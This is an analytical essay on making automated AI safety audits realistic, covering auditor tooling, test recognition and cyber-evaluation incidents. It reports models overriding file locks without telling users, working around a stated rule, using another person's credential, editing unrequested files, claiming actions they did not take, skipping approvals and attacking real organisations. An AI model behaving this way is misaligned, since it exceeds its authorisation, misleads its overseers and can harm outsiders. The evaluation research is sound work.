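When the auditor could read transcripts of the target's behaviour on ImpossibleBench, cheating scores rose in all four pairings, in one case from 1.7 to 6.1. Giving it only the abstract of the ImpossibleBench paper produced most of that increase. When Slater and colleagues used their own scoring with Kissane and colleagues' scenarios, the effect disappeared. A rate from an automated audit therefore depends partly on what the auditor knew to try.

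### When the task gives the test away

Real materials help less if the story seems contrived. In one of Kissane and colleagues' scenarios, the target receives alerts that it will be shut down and can prevent it. Adding the library to the original seed left the win rate against a mixed set of real transcripts near zero. Rewriting the seed raised it to 15.0%, and adding the library as well raised it only to 19.3%.

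More natural user messages don't solve this problem either. In *Tools to generate realistic prompts help surprisingly little with Petri audit realism*, researchers gave the auditor a model that imitates how real people write to chatbots, and used it in scenarios about sycophancy, in which a model tells users what they want to hear. The win rate of the first message alone rose from 23% to 47%, but whole transcripts did no better than before. The judge mentioned unrealistic user behaviour in 7% of cases instead of 21%, but still often pointed to the harmful subject and to conversations that developed too neatly. The harmful subject also made it suspicious of real conversations, but it rarely mistook a real conversation for a test because of a neat storyline. Having the auditor plan less tidy conversations might therefore improve realism more than improving its wording would.

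Some real jobs also look like tests. An agent that finds a colleague's password in a file, or reads an email about its own replacement, is in an unusual situation even if nobody arranged it. A low win rate for such a scenario doesn't show that it is unlike deployment, because the judge may be marking it down only for being unusual.

### Running the model in its real harness

Ahlqvist and colleagues' tool, DISH, replaces more of the invented environment by running the target inside its developer's own coding product. According to Meridian Labs' *Dish*, which documents the tool, the product supplies its own system prompt, tool definitions and reminders, and the auditor plays the user. An evaluator can also load a real repository, so the target gets the actual contents when it opens a file.

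The win rate rose from 9% to 21% for Claude Sonnet 4.6. For Claude Opus 4.7, Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.5 Flash, it started at 2% or less and reached only 2% or 3%. The increases were statistically significant only for Sonnet and GPT-5.5. The models voiced suspicion about as often as before. Each model ran only in its own company's harness, so the gains might depend on the model having been trained in that harness.

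They combined this with critique refinement, which spends more computation on each of the auditor's messages. The auditor drafts a message, and a copy of the target model explains what makes it look like part of a test. The auditor then revises the draft, and another copy of the target picks the version it judges more realistic. In the fullest form used for the main results, four drafts each go through two rounds of this, and the resulting versions are compared in pairs, with one eliminated each time, until one remains. Without the real harness, critique refinement raised Sonnet 4.6's win rate from 10% to 26% and Gemini 3.5 Flash's from 14% to 23%. Opus 4.8 (2% to 7%) and GPT-5.5 (1% to 6%) gained less.

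The same model shapes the audit and then judges its realism, so some of the gain may come from fitting the audit to that model's criteria for what looks like a test. Other models scored the targets' voiced suspicion, so the drop in suspicion is a useful separate check. The drop was clear for three of the four targets, while GPT-5.5 voiced almost no suspicion to begin with.

Critique refinement also changed which kinds of misconduct appeared. In the ordinary audits, GPT-5.5's worst behaviour was mostly drastic action nobody had requested, such as emailing a regulator. This happened when it found documented wrongdoing, was bluntly ordered to leave the matter alone and had nobody to turn to. The refined audits never combined these three conditions. In them, GPT-5.5 raised its concerns through the available channels instead, and its overall score for concerning behaviour fell.

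For the other three models, the score rose. Sonnet 4.6 refused harmful requests that were stated openly in ordinary audits, but it often went along with harm that a plausible user introduced gradually into routine work, even after it had identified the problem in its reasoning. Opus 4.8 more often reported actions it hadn't performed and more often skipped approval steps. The more realistic audits were longer and their system prompts included approval steps, so it had more opportunities to do both. An average over all four models would have hidden that the scores moved in opposite directions.

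This is good evidence that a contrived test can misrepresent a model's faults, but weaker evidence that the refined audits represent them accurately, because refinement also made the auditor follow its instructions less closely. The effect was largest for GPT-5.5, where the score for how well audits followed their seeds fell from 0.88 to 0.73. GPT-5.5's critiques mentioned the scenario's purpose in about 9% of cases, compared with 49% for Opus 4.8's, so they often made an audit more realistic by steering it away from what it was meant to test. GPT-5.5's concerning behaviour still fell in the audits that stayed on topic.

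Ahlqvist and colleagues also recreated 50 real Claude Code sessions, starting each audit with the real user's first message so that the tasks were ordinary. But neither the real harness nor critique refinement alone brought the win rate to 20% for Sonnet 4.6 or Opus 4.8. Something other than the task still distinguished the simulated sessions from real ones.

### Continuing real sessions

Lim and Neo avoided inventing most of their test material by starting from 100 real Claude Code sessions in SWE-chat. They cut each session at a suitable point and had an auditor continue it for at most three exchanges. Kimi K3, GPT-5.6 Terra and DeepSeek V4 Pro each continued all 100 sessions in three scenarios, for 900 audits.

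In a sample of 90 audits from ten sessions, the continuations had a win rate of 0.42, and the sessions they came from had a win rate of 0.43. Ordinary Petri audits of the same scenarios, which did not begin with part of a real session, had a win rate of 0.29. None of the models stated outright that it was in a test, but five of the 900 transcripts contained a remark that might have meant this, as did one of 100 unaltered real sessions.

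The near-tie between 0.42 and 0.43 is less impressive than it looks, because the continued transcripts included their real beginnings. A judge who reads a long genuine session with a short invented ending may call it genuine without looking closely at the ending. The choice of session accounted for 92% of the variation in win rate. Asking a judge to find where the invented ending begins, or to compare only the invented ending with the real one, would be a harder test. The judge was also the same model as the auditor, DeepSeek V4 Flash, and might not detect patterns typical of its own writing.

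However, the real beginning is a strength as far as the target is concerned, because the history it reads is full of the half-finished work and stray remarks that sessions invented by an auditor tend to lack.

### Three opportunities to overreach

In one scenario, the agent has to edit a file that turns out to be read-only. In another, its own credential fails when it tries to submit code, and a colleague's credential is stored nearby. In the last, the user only asks questions, such as why something is slow, and never requests a change. These are the ranges across the three models:

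| Scenario | What counted | Sessions out of 100 | Highest rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read-only file | Unlocking the file or writing to it another way | 87–94 | GPT-5.6 Terra |
| Colleague's credential | Using it | 1–6 | DeepSeek V4 Pro |
| Questions only | Changing any file | 6–31 | Kimi K3 |

A broader judge scored every audit for overreach from 1 to 10. Each model's average score varied by 0.47 to 0.67 points across scenarios, while models in the same scenario differed by at most 0.43. The scenario therefore affected scores more than the model did here, though other scenarios or a less similar set of models could reverse that. About 70% of audits got the lowest score, so all the averages were between 1 and 2 and the differences were bound to be small.

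The rate of 1 to 6 sessions in 100 for the credential scenario includes runs in which the agent never ran a command that would have revealed the colleague's credential, so the rate among agents that had the opportunity is higher. In the scenario with only questions, a person who checked ten of the judge's labels disagreed with three, because the agent had changed only comments or documentation in those sessions. Kimi's 31 sessions may include many such changes.

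The agents often treated the read-only file as something to repair. GPT-5.6 Terra, for instance, found that ordinary write permission wasn't enough because someone had also marked the file as unchangeable. It removed that mark, edited the file and didn't tell the user it had unlocked it. The agents hadn't been told why the file was locked, so some of them may have thought the lock was a fault.

Lim and Neo tested this by adding a one-sentence rule to the project's instruction file that prohibited editing read-only files or changing their permissions. Terra and DeepSeek then stopped getting round the protection entirely, and Kimi did so much less often, in 13 of 100 sessions. In one of those sessions, Kimi acknowledged the rule as a hard constraint and concluded, "I need to work around it." So the read-only protection alone did little to show these models what the owner wanted.

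Kimi's average overreach score rose slightly, from 1.78 to 1.89, although Kimi got past far fewer locks. The judge may have treated a bypass as more serious when it broke a stated rule, or Kimi may have overreached in other ways. Someone who read only the average would conclude that the rule didn't help.

These audits were still simulations. The system prompt imitated Claude Code's, no real program ran, and the auditor invented the contents of any file it hadn't already seen. Every session began with work by a Claude model, and models from other companies had to continue it. The experiments on inherited goal drift suggest that this could matter, since another model's history can influence a model that would otherwise behave well. Lim and Neo didn't measure whether the targets noticed that the earlier work wasn't theirs.

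### When a supposed test reaches real systems

Research on the realism of test environments mostly focuses on the risk that a model will recognise a test and behave better than it would in deployment. A model can also mistake real systems for part of a test and cause harm.

Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes evaluations that asked Claude models to break into fictional companies on a closed network. The prompt described the environment as a simulation without internet access, but the machines were connected because of a misunderstanding with an outside partner. When the models reached real organisations, they mostly assumed these were part of the exercise. Anthropic reviewed 141,006 runs and found that in six of them, models had gained unauthorised access to a total of three organisations.

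Most of the 141,006 runs may never have offered a way to reach a real system, so the rate of six in 141,006 doesn't estimate how likely a model is to attack one. The models' reactions are more informative. Claude Opus 4.7 recognised that it had reached a real company and carried on in all four of its runs. Claude Mythos 5 considered that it might be on the real internet, then convinced itself that it wasn't, partly because the system's date was in 2026. A newer internal model eventually recognised that its target was real and stopped. Anthropic cautions that three incidents aren't a controlled comparison.

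In these cases, the evaluators' prompt described a limit on the environment that didn't exist, although the harness could have enforced it by cutting the connection. The false description led the models to discount evidence that they had left the simulation. A model trained on many realistic tests might also learn that convincing details are weak evidence that a situation is real, though these incidents don't show that this happened.

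The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) had a related incident, although it had deliberately given the agents internet access. AISI's *Incident Report* covers 122 runs of a cybersecurity exercise with seven models. In ten runs, agents took a total of 19 unsanctioned actions aimed at real people and organisations, including attempts at deception. AISI found no resulting harm. Claude Mythos 5 took such actions in nine of its 43 runs and GPT-5.6 Sol in one of its 35. These fractions are only a rough guide because the runs weren't independent. Some agents found and reused accounts that an earlier one had left behind.

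AISI couldn't establish when the agents believed they were acting in the real world. It also found that the prompt in some runs wrongly led the agent to think no solution existed within the rules, which resembles the blocked routes in *Instrumental Choices*. But agents also overstepped in some runs with correct instructions. AISI hadn't told the agents to leave outsiders alone, because it had assumed that models with safety training wouldn't need that instruction.

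In both incidents, the agents used connections that were already open, whereas the attack on Hugging Face involved breaking out of a confined environment. Both organisations had switched off some of the safeguards in the public versions of these models, so the results are weak evidence of how often ordinary users would see such behaviour.

Evaluators can keep an agent from reaching any real system as a precaution, but they sometimes want a real network because it makes a test more like deployment. AISI now plans to allow only specific connections, watch runs as they happen and check that every task has a permitted solution. Anthropic thinks a prompt that clearly stated which systems were in scope might have been enough to prevent its incidents. But relying on a prompt alone would be unwise, because Kimi K3 sometimes worked around a rule it had just quoted.

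### What a test report should state

A refusal rate from a chat without tools is a poor guide to the same model with tools, so naming the model isn't enough. A report would be more useful with these details as well:

| Part of the test | What to state |
|---|---|
| Harness | Its version and full opening text, and whether it is the real product or an imitation |
| Tools | Every definition, and which tools run real programs and which return text written by a model |
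| Access | What the files, credentials and network actually allowed, and how the evaluators checked |
| Authorisation | Every rule the agent received, where it appeared and whether software enforced it |
| Feedback | The wording of errors and refusals, the number of attempts, and whether the official route worked |
| Ways out | Whether the agent could ask, report or stop, and what happened if it did |
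| Opportunity | How many runs put the agent in the situation under test |
| Auditor | Its model and instructions, and whether it could rephrase or retry until the target misbehaved |
| Recognition | Voiced suspicion, how much reasoning was readable, and the win rate with its judge, its real transcripts and a score for genuine sessions |

Lim and Neo's appendix is a good model for part of this. It gives the exact identifier of every model, the limit on exchanges, the number of runs per session and the auditor's prompt. It also says that a routing service selected the provider for two of the three targets, which someone repeating the study would need to know.

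Evaluators need to check the row on access by testing it, since Anthropic's prompt described an open network as closed. They can try to make the forbidden connection or open the protected file themselves before the first run. They should also count the agent's attempts separately from its successes.

The row on opportunity lets an owner combine the test result with her own logs. If an agent came across a credential in only 10 of 100 runs and misused it in 3, its misuse rate when it had the opportunity was 3 in 10. She can multiply that rate by how often her own agent comes across other people's credentials to estimate how often it would misuse them.

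It also helps to repeat a test with one permission, rule or error message changed. In the first version of the read-only scenario, GPT-5.6 Terra and Kimi K3 were almost equally likely to get past the lock. They differed only after Lim and Neo added a sentence telling the models not to.
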